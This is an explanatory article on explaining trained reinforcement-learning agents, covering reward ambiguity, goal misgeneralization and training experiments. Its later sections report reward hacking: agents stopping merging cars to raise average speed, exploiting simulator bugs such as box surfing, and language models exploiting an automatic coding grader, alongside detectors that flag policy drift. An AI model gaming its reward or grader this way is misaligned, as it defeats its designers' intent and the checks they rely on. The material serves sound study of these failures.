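# Explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents after training

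## Policies, trajectories and what it means to explain behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to control robots, to play Go and complex video games, and to train language models to write code and operate software tools. Engineers choose the reward, and training finds a way of acting that earns it. The result is usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a reader can't tell from those numbers why the agent does one thing and not another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to answer that question, most often after training has finished.

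### The basic terms

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment has a state, a complete description of the world at that moment. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy may always pick the same action in the same situation, or it may give each available action a probability and sample from those probabilities, in which case π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. Researchers also call it an episode or a rollout, or a transcript when the agent is a language model.

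The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter for newcomers, gives two reasons for the discount: a reward now is worth more than the same reward later, and without a discount the sum of rewards over an endless run may not converge to a finite value. Suppose a warehouse robot loses 1 point for each of two steps spent driving, then gains 10 for a delivery on the third step. With γ = 0.9, its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Without discounting, it would be 8.

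The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. If the robot had set out along a longer aisle and delivered one step later, its return would have been −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. So, if chance plays no part, the Q-values at the start are 6.2 for the short aisle and 4.58 for the long one. The gap between them measures how much the choice matters, and some methods use such gaps to pick out moments worth showing to a person.

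Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce. The probability of any one trajectory is a product:

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state and P gives the probability of each next state. Only the π terms describe the agent. A robot may stop halfway down an aisle because of its policy or because a box fell in front of it, and a single recording may not show which.

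The formula also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but often it does not. A robot that cannot see behind a shelf gets the same observation whether or not somebody is standing there, and it will act the same way in both cases unless it remembers something useful from earlier. Researchers call such an environment partially observed.

### What makes an environment complex

One could print the policy for a small enough game as a table and read it. Real policies can be far too large for this, as was the case for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical game lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess. At each step the agent received about 16,000 values and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, while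 a chess player has around 35 to choose from. Each team saw only the part of the map near its own units and buildings, so the policy, a network of about 159 million parameters, used the history of its observations to choose actions.

Each of these features makes behaviour harder to explain. In a long episode, an action may pay off thousands of steps later, so a viewer cannot see what it was good for. When there are very many states, recordings can cover only a small fraction of them. When some information is hidden from the agent, a full replay can mislead viewers, because an action that looks senseless with the whole map in view may have been sensible given what the agent had seen. When other agents take part, the same policy can look cautious against one opponent and reckless against another.

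Language models now work in environments of this sort. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this work with the older practice of training on human preferences, in which each run lasted one step. The model received a prompt, wrote one response and got a score. A language-model agent acts over many steps and sees only part of its world at each, such as a search result or a user's message. It can write ordinary text or issue commands that call a tool or change something outside the conversation. It receives a reward when the task is complete, and sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way. A final reward alone does not show which steps were responsible for it.

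### Kinds of explanation

Some researchers avoid unreadable policies by training ones that people can read, such as a short set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. The policy then serves as its own explanation. Post-hoc methods instead explain a policy after it has been trained, whether or not it is readable. One common form is a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the original. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and counted 54 that made the policy readable by design and 34 that built a readable surrogate.

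The difference affects how much checking an explanation needs. *ReShap* (2026), a paper on surrogates, reserves "behaviorally aligned" for policies that are readable by design, where explanation and behaviour match automatically. A surrogate can only be "behaviorally consistent", and someone has to verify that by comparing its actions with those of the original policy. The degree of match is called fidelity. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that even when fidelity is good, the explanation is of the surrogate and not the original policy. They also warn against plausible rationalisations that aren't based on how the agent decides, since these can increase people's trust without justifying it.

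Explanations also differ in how much they cover. They may address one action ("why did the car brake here?"), one trajectory ("which moments decided this run?") or the policy as a whole. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys, including one by Saulières, and counted papers by what they explain. This added two further targets, the agent's objective and the course of its learning.

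| What the method explains | A typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
| Action | Why this action at this step? | 105 |
| Learning | Why did training lead to this policy? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which steps decided how this run ended? | 11 |
| Objective | What is the agent optimising? | 3 |

Nine in ten of these papers concern whole policies or single actions. The exact split is less reliable than that figure because researchers have no agreed way to classify the work. For example, Milani and colleagues class surrogate decision trees as explanations of single actions, while Saulières classes them as explanations of policies. Rachum and colleagues also left out work whose main aim was to build trust, verify safety or summarise a policy. Saulières's survey stops at 2024, so it does not cover the recent investigations of language-model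 agents. Still, only 17 papers examine how training produced the policy, which is a small number given developers' obvious interest in the question.

### Behaviour as a recurring pattern

Many complaints about agents fit none of the five rows. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that chooses from millions of songs and works well, except that it plays Europe's *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. The engineer needs to know why it plays the song so often. Explaining a single action wouldn't help, since the song is good and the engineer may find nothing wrong with any one of those requests. Explaining the whole policy would cover everything the recommender does with its other songs, most of which is irrelevant.

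They therefore treat behaviour as a distinct concept, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom being a smoker meant being liable to light a pipe in certain circumstances. In their sense, a behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose, recurs across episodes and comes in degrees. It also has a limited scope, so some situations, or some parts of an action, have no bearing on it. For example, a warehouse robot's speeding towards people is such a behaviour, and how well the robot scans barcodes is irrelevant to it.

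To make this precise, they define a behaviour measure as any function m: Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of possible policies. It gives each policy a single number, which is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the recommender, m could be the average probability of playing that one song over a fixed sample of requests, which would be about 0.1. For tailgating, they take a set of observations in which the car is close behind another and average 1 − π(slow down | o) over the set. The calculation needs only the policy's action probabilities on a fixed list of observations, so it doesn't require running the simulator again. With suitable functions, one can also differentiate the result with respect to the network's parameters to find how a small change in each parameter would strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

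Their worked example is a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The reward subtracts 1 for a collision and adds up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right. Over the first 4 million steps of training, the car learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the added reward for speed outweighed the penalties for the extra crashes. To track this, the researchers picked six observations in which turning left, turning right or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, and defined m as the average probability of the fatal action.

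Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that six hand-picked moments are little to base a definition of a behaviour on. A measure of overtaking that uses observations 20 metres behind the next car will give a low score to a policy that pulls out at 10 metres, though anyone watching would say that it overtakes. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so a measure that includes them will pick up noise. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, which a simple average does not capture. The definition is looser than the four properties that motivate it, since even the probability of one action in one situation is a function from policies to numbers and so counts as a behaviour. Rachum and colleagues provide a way to state exactly what somebody wants explained, which the surveyed methods lacked, but they leave the explaining to later work.

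### Why this rather than that

A question about behaviour usually implies a comparison. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, uses the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the unrealised alternative the foil. A good answer cites a cause of the fact that is missing from the history of the foil.

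Naming the foil also makes an event easier to explain. A complete explanation would have to list all the event's causes, whereas a contrastive one needs only the difference between two cases. But people often leave the foil unstated, and an engineer who guesses it incorrectly will answer the wrong question.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes questions with a hypothetical foil ("why P rather than Q?") from questions that compare two things that really happened ("why P now, but Q then?"). Behaviour measures can express both. Suppose a car in a given situation overtakes with probability 0.7 and stays in its lane with probability 0.2. Then π(overtake | o) − π(stay | o) = 0.5, and asking why the car overtakes rather than stays becomes asking why this number is high. For two actual situations, the measure is the difference between the probabilities of the same action in each.

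### Three senses of "why"

Even once the foil is settled, a "why" question can have different meanings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished "how come?" from "what for?". Physics explains how planets come to be round, but their roundness serves no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer had a use for round ones. In biology, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen drew a finer distinction in 1963, separating the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour from its development in the individual, its evolutionary history and its survival value (Nesse, 2018, *Tinbergen's four questions*). *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates these four questions for AI, replacing an animal's development with training data, architecture and other engineering choices.

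Three senses of explanation matter most for a trained agent: what triggers the act, what the act achieves for the agent, and what in training produced the tendency. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops while pedestrians cross. The pedestrians are the trigger, because the car would not have stopped without them. Stopping keeps them safe, because the car would otherwise have run them over. Both answers compare what happened with something that did not, first an empty road and then a car that kept driving. If the car learned by reinforcement, its training may provide a further explanation. For instance, runs that ended in a collision may have lost reward, and training then made braking more likely.

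These answers call for different evidence. To test a claim about a trigger, a researcher can remove the pedestrians from the car's input and see whether the car still brakes. A claim about purpose implies that the agent will reach the same result by another route when the usual one is closed, as a driver going home takes a detour round a blocked road. Testing a claim about training requires the training records or a second training run with something changed.

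People prefer explanations of behaviour that refer to goals. Gyevnar and colleagues had 382 participants rate explanations of driving scenes that other participants had written. Explanations written in response to a prompt about the car's goal scored higher than those describing how a change to the scene would have changed the car's actions, and the more an explanation seemed to concern goals, the higher people rated it. But the scenes were short animations that the researchers had designed, with no trained policy behind them, so the ratings measure how satisfying people found the explanations and not whether they were accurate about a policy. Goal-based explanations therefore call for care, because people will tend to like them whether or not they are true.

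In reinforcement learning, one can always give such an account by saying that the agent chose an action because it raises the return. A Q-value quantifies this claim, but it depends on the reward the designers chose and the consequences of the action, and would be the same whether or not the network represents either. On the simulated highway, the reward gained from speed exceeded the reward lost to the added crashes, which explains why training favoured faster driving. This doesn't show whether the finished policy weighs speed against risk or has only learned to accelerate when the road ahead looks a certain way.

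## Theory: what a reward function leaves open about behaviour

The simulated highway car illustrates a wider gap between what a reward function specifies and how the trained policy works. Many policies can earn the same return, and many reward functions can account for the same policy. Theorists have worked out how large this gap can be.

### From reward to behaviour

An agent starts in the third cell of a corridor of eight cells. It sees the whole corridor and can step left or right. In every training run a coin lies in the eighth cell, at the right-hand end, and reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The quickest route takes five steps, and with γ = 0.9 a reward on the fifth step adds 0.9⁴ = 0.656 to the return, which is the most any policy can earn. The policies "go right" and "go to the coin" both earn this amount. If someone then moves the coin to the first cell, two steps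 to the left of the start, "go right" earns 0 and "go to the coin" earns 0.9.

The two policies earn the same expected return in training because that return is an average over the runs that training produces. What a policy would do in any other situation does not affect it. The coin could be in any of the other seven cells, and the agent in any of the seven cells without the coin, which makes 49 other situations with two possible actions each. So there are 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, ways to complete a policy that goes right during training, and all of them earn 0.656 in training.

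Defining the reward more carefully would not separate the two goals, because as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end of the corridor, any reward for touching it is also a reward for reaching the end. The corridor is a simplified version of a video-game experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, the agent ran to the end of the level and usually ignored a coin that the researchers had moved. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

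### From behaviour to reward

When we say that an agent "is trying to reach the right-hand end", we infer a goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this inference as the problem of finding the reward function behind a given policy. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the policy is optimal and that the observer knows how the environment responds to each action.

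Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition on the reward. Suppose the reward r depends only on the state, and call the policy's chosen action in each state a₁. Let P with subscript a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. The value V of a state, meaning the return expected from it, is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = r + γP_{a₁}V. The policy is optimal exactly when a₁ leads on average to states worth at least as much as those that any other action leads to. Solving for V and substituting gives

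(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where I is the identity matrix.

Many rewards satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every action is then equally good. Doubling a solution gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together. For an agent that always goes right, the solutions would include a reward for the coin, a reward for touching the end wall, and a reward that rises with each cell to the right.

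To choose among compatible rewards, Ng and Russell picked the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They presented this as a heuristic, since the behaviour does not show that the true reward has a wide margin. Later methods choose differently. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) sorts them into those that pick one compatible reward arbitrarily, those that guard against the worst compatible reward, and those that average over rewards using prior probabilities.

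### Reward shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a case in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

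Klassen's lecture takes its title from a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), which identifies the additions that never cause this problem. They have the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with 0 for a state that ends the run. An agent that rides in a circle now loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Over a whole run, the +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every run from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does. Klassen's proof reaches the same result for single choices. Each optimal Q-value changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action stays best.

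In the corridor, let Φ be the number of cells the agent has advanced to the right of its start, except at the coin, where Φ is 0. The agent then receives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for its first four steps and −3 for reaching the coin. The discounted total is still 0.656, and going to the coin is still the best policy, even though the reward function now penalises reaching it. An observer who sees only the optimal policy cannot distinguish this reward function from the original.

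Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant may make a different policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. Watching the agent learn may not reveal shaping either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved for several learning algorithms that an agent with shaped rewards makes the same updates throughout training as an agent without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential.

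### What unlimited data would reveal

Shaping is one of several sources of ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for different kinds of evidence, which changes to a reward function are undetectable even with unlimited data. They assumed a finite environment whose state the agent fully observes.

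| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Q-values | Moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same |
| A noisy policy of a known form | The change above, and potential-based shaping |
| An optimal policy that shows every best action | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Recorded runs of that optimal policy | The change above, and almost any reward in states the runs never visit |

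A noisy policy reveals more about the reward function than an optimal one because the frequency of its mistakes depends on the gaps between Q-values. The warehouse robot's Q-values were 6.2 for the short aisle and 4.58 for the long one. An optimal robot always takes the short aisle, whether the gap is 1.62 or 100. Suppose instead that the robot picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, it takes the short aisle e^1.62 ≈ 5 times as often as the long one, and an observer who knows β can recover the gap from these frequencies. Shaping lowers both Q-values by the same amount, so it does not change the frequencies, and the observer cannot detect it from them.

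Much of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment, because the compatible rewards mostly lead to the same actions. It matters when the environment changes. Suppose an aisle leads to the east dock or the west dock with equal probability. A reward of 5 at each dock averages 5, and so does a reward of 12 at the east dock and −2 at the west, so the Q-values are the same under both. If the east dock then closes and the aisle always leads west, the robot should expect 5 under the first reward and −2 under the second.

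Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the probabilities of the next state differ between two environments, rewards that fit the first environment perfectly can have any average value in the second. This result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the observer cannot shift it between docks in this way.

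### Separating goals from errors and beliefs

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how well the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function r and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(r) = π.

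They proved that every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because for any policy π there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. For example, three explanations fit everything the corridor agent does, including walking away from a coin on its left. It may be competently heading for the right-hand end, it may be seeking the coin with a faulty planner that assumes coins are always on the right, or it may be trying to avoid the right-hand end with a planner that always picks the worst action.

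A preference for simple explanations does not exclude the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. A program for a sensible pair can run the planner on the reward to produce the policy, and a few more lines can turn that policy into a planner that always outputs it, paired with a reward of zero. The shortest program for this strange pair is therefore never much longer than the one for the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner's aims also takes only a few lines, so an explanation in which the agent fails at the opposite goal is about as simple as one in which it succeeds at the original goal.

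This argument depends on a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. They conclude that an observer must make some assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. Wrong assumptions cause errors of their own, which Skalse and Abate (2024) treat as a separate problem from ambiguity in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

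Even an agent that has a known goal and makes no mistakes can be unpredictable, because its actions also depend on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an agent that maximises a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for five equally common types of patient, and only types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

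The training data contain nothing about how types 2, 3 and 5 fare with good blood pressure, so the system could have learned various things about them. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that match the training data exactly. Under one, treatment 0 would succeed for 1/5 of the patients on the second drug and treatment 1 for 4/5. Under the other, the figures are 4/5 and 2/5. The system's choice would depend on which model it had learned, and we can't tell that from its past decisions.

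By their theorem, an observer can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision does better under every model that fits the data. Decisions are easier to rule out when the change in environment imposes conditions that were already common in training. Observed behaviour therefore constrains what an agent will do in a new environment, though in the medical example it does not rule out either treatment.

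### Expected value and minimax regret

If a reward leaves so many policies open, a different training objective might exclude the bad ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared two objectives for an agent that trains on many versions of an environment, called levels. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ, and let Λ be a probability distribution over levels. Standard training maximises expected value over a fixed distribution:

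maximise over π: E_{θ∼Λ}[V(π; θ)].

Suppose the coin is on the left in 1% of the corridor's training levels. "Go right" now earns 0.99 × 0.656 = 0.650 on average, and "go to the coin" earns 0.659, a difference of only 0.009. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best return could produce either policy. If the coin is on the left in 90% of levels after training, "go right" earns 0.81 less than the best policy.

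The other objective uses regret, which is the return a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the same level:

G(π; θ) = max_{π′} V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the levels to make it as large as possible:

minimise over π: max_Λ E_{θ∼Λ}[G(π; θ)].

The adversary always puts the coin on the left when the policy is "go right", which gives a regret of 0.9. It can find no level where "go to the coin" has any regret. The regret no longer depends on how rare left-hand coins were in the original training levels.

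Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both points in general. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls more than an amount C short of the best return for the intended one. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training and a larger fraction β of later use. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere loses no return in the other levels, so it loses at most α in training. If training can yield any policy within ε of the best and α is no larger than ε, it may yield this one, which then falls short by more than βC in later use. If training contains no distinguishing levels, this can happen even when training maximises return exactly.

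For minimax regret, they showed that any policy within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best return on every distribution over the same levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε under any distribution over the levels, including the one it is later run on.

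This guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the rare levels and come close to finding the worst ones, and if the reward is correct in those levels. If the policy cannot see everything relevant about the level, the bound loosens by the regret that no policy could avoid. The guarantee covers only returns on the specified levels, not levels outside that set or what the network represents internally. In the grid-world tests that accompany the proofs, current regret-based methods usually reduced misgeneralisation compared with standard training but did not eliminate it.

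### What narrows the possibilities in practice

These theorems all prove that a misleading policy or explanation exists, but not how often training would produce one. Most of the corridor's 560 trillion policies are erratic, turning left or right with no pattern as the coin moves. A neural network applies the same parameters to every situation and tends to treat similar situations alike, so a researcher can reasonably set nearly all of those policies aside. But a preference for simplicity can still favour the wrong goal. "Go right" is at least as simple as "go to the coin", since it does not require recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour unintended goals that depend on simpler features or that the agent achieves more often.

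Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how regular such behaviour is. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some for one goal and some for two in succession. They then gave each agent mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. To test whether the choices were consistent, they assigned each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ converts any number to a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest, although training did not require the choices to be consistent.

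The choices also depended on the agents' history. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and a model with 57 fitted numbers predicted the preferences of 298 agents from their training alone far better than chance. It still predicted the preferences of agents with two training stages when it was fitted only to agents with one. This is good evidence that the possibilities are much narrower in practice than in theory, at least for these agents. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. Their agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. This suggests that a network's built-in preferences can differ between settings and need to be checked in each one.

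Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that observing agents pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity if the agents' choices include a specific kind of randomness. For example, the shaped corridor reward produces the same best policy as the original reward when γ = 0.9, but when γ = 0.5 the shaping terms no longer cancel, and an agent next to the coin does better to turn back than to accept the penalty of 3. This method requires an agent that learns the best policy afresh under each condition, but someone explaining a finished policy usually has only that policy, which does not re-optimise when the environment changes.

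Such a person can still move the coin and watch. One run with the coin on the left can distinguish "go right" from "go to the coin", but not from "go to the end wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to choose between similar readings of their agent. Testing one of the corridor's 49 unseen situations still leaves 2⁴⁸ possible policies, so any wider conclusion depends on the assumption that untested situations resemble tested ones. No test of behaviour can distinguish an agent pursuing a goal well from one pursuing the opposite goal badly, but both accounts predict the same actions, so the predictions do not depend on which account is chosen. In the proofs about inferring goals and beliefs, the observer also sees only behaviour and its consequences, so the proofs do not limit what someone could learn by examining the network or the record of its training.

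## Training experiments: behaviour the reward did not predict

Many researchers have failed to foresee what an agent would do, even though they wrote its reward and watched it train. Their experiments show which behaviours training tends to produce, out of all those the reward permits. They also show what else could have helped predict the result, such as the rules of the simulator, the mix of training levels, the learning algorithm or the random seed.

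### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of one to three simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At every step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents that strayed too far outside the arena lost 10 points. A game lasted 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team earned points. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but no part of the reward concerned objects.

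| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
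| 458 million | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers called the fifth strategy box surfing. It works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, and a box moves with the agent gripping it.

To track the stages, Baker and colleagues watched games and recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Fort building appeared as more moving and locking of boxes during the preparation phase, and ramp use as more ramp movement after it. Box surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement. These measures are hard to interpret without watching the games, because the distance a box moved does not show where it went. The reward was also a poor guide to the stages. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all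 the boxes.

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the team. A person who knows the reward and what boxes and ramps do can predict them. Box surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

Someone who knew about the quirk could have predicted that surfing was possible, but not that agents would learn it. Baker and colleagues found that, under the same reward, the number of stages depended on how varied the training games were. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when there was one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, while single agents reached only two. In some of the games without walls, hiders carried boxes around as shields. Progress also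 depended on the critic, a second network that estimates the expected return and is used to train the policy. When the critic received only the agents' own observations, the agents never got past using ramps.

The team also wrongly predicted how hiders would behave in a variant of the game where seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to protect the food by building a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still could not move, then walled them in with boxes. This protects the food just as well and earns the same reward.

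### Rewards with deliberate flaws

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately trained agents on flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For simulated tasks in traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid, they wrote a "true" reward to judge the results and one or more flawed versions, called proxies, for training. Some of the nine proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one traffic proxy covered only part of the road. They trained networks of different sizes, the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

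In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those the fall was abrupt. One task was to control self-driving cars joining a motorway. The true reward was based partly on short journey times, while the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road so that the motorway traffic could keep moving. Suppose 20 cars average 20 metres per second when one of them merges, but the other 19 average 22 when that car stops on the slip road. Stopping it raises the average speed of all 20 cars from 20 to 20.9, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

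Anyone could have found this loophole by calculating on paper. But the behaviour of the smaller networks was little help in predicting when trained agents would start to exploit it, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough. Checking that the two rewards usually agree would not have been enough either. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs in most of the cases they examined, and in some of these the agents still learned to exploit the difference.

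More capable agents did not always do worse. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and agents with larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the game. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it survived without doing anything. Like box surfing, this behaviour depended on the simulator.

The results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced that risk. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient who could not easily afford treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A doctor might well prefer the larger networks' policies.

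Pan and colleagues also tested whether comparing the new policy with a trusted one could reveal the change. At intervals during a run, they measured how far the new policy's action probabilities differed from those of the trusted policy, a smaller network that people had checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average difference scored 89% on a traffic task and 45% on the epidemic task. Another, based on the range of differences, scored 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on one of the traffic tasks. A policy that differs from the trusted one is therefore not always bad, and a user would need to know which measure suits the task.

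*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) later reported a similar threshold in language models. In its coding tasks, models visibly exploited the automatic grader only above a certain scale, and only once direct probing showed that they could model the grader.

### Three kinds of failure

The motorway agent is an example of reward hacking, since it earned a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that goal misgeneralization, by contrast, can happen even when the reward is correct. A third possibility is that the agent can't cope with the new situation.

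| Failure | Score on the training reward | Is the agent competent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | Yes | Stops cars on the slip road to raise average speed |
| Goal misgeneralization | High in training, low in a new situation | Yes | Runs past a coin to reach the end of the level |
| Incompetence | Low | No | Gets stuck on an obstacle |

Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward can distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. A high score suggests that the problem is the reward, while a low score suggests that it is what the agent learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together, when the reward is flawed and the agent then generalises badly from it.

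Whether an agent fails because of incompetence or goal misgeneralization affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment. A more accurate model would reduce the agent's mistakes, but it would also help an agent with the wrong goal reach that goal more reliably.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether a run τ looks goal-directed. It compares two averages:

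p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agent is the probability of the run under an agent pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights η. The second probability is that of the same run under a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action, averaged over possible rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average larger than the device probability.

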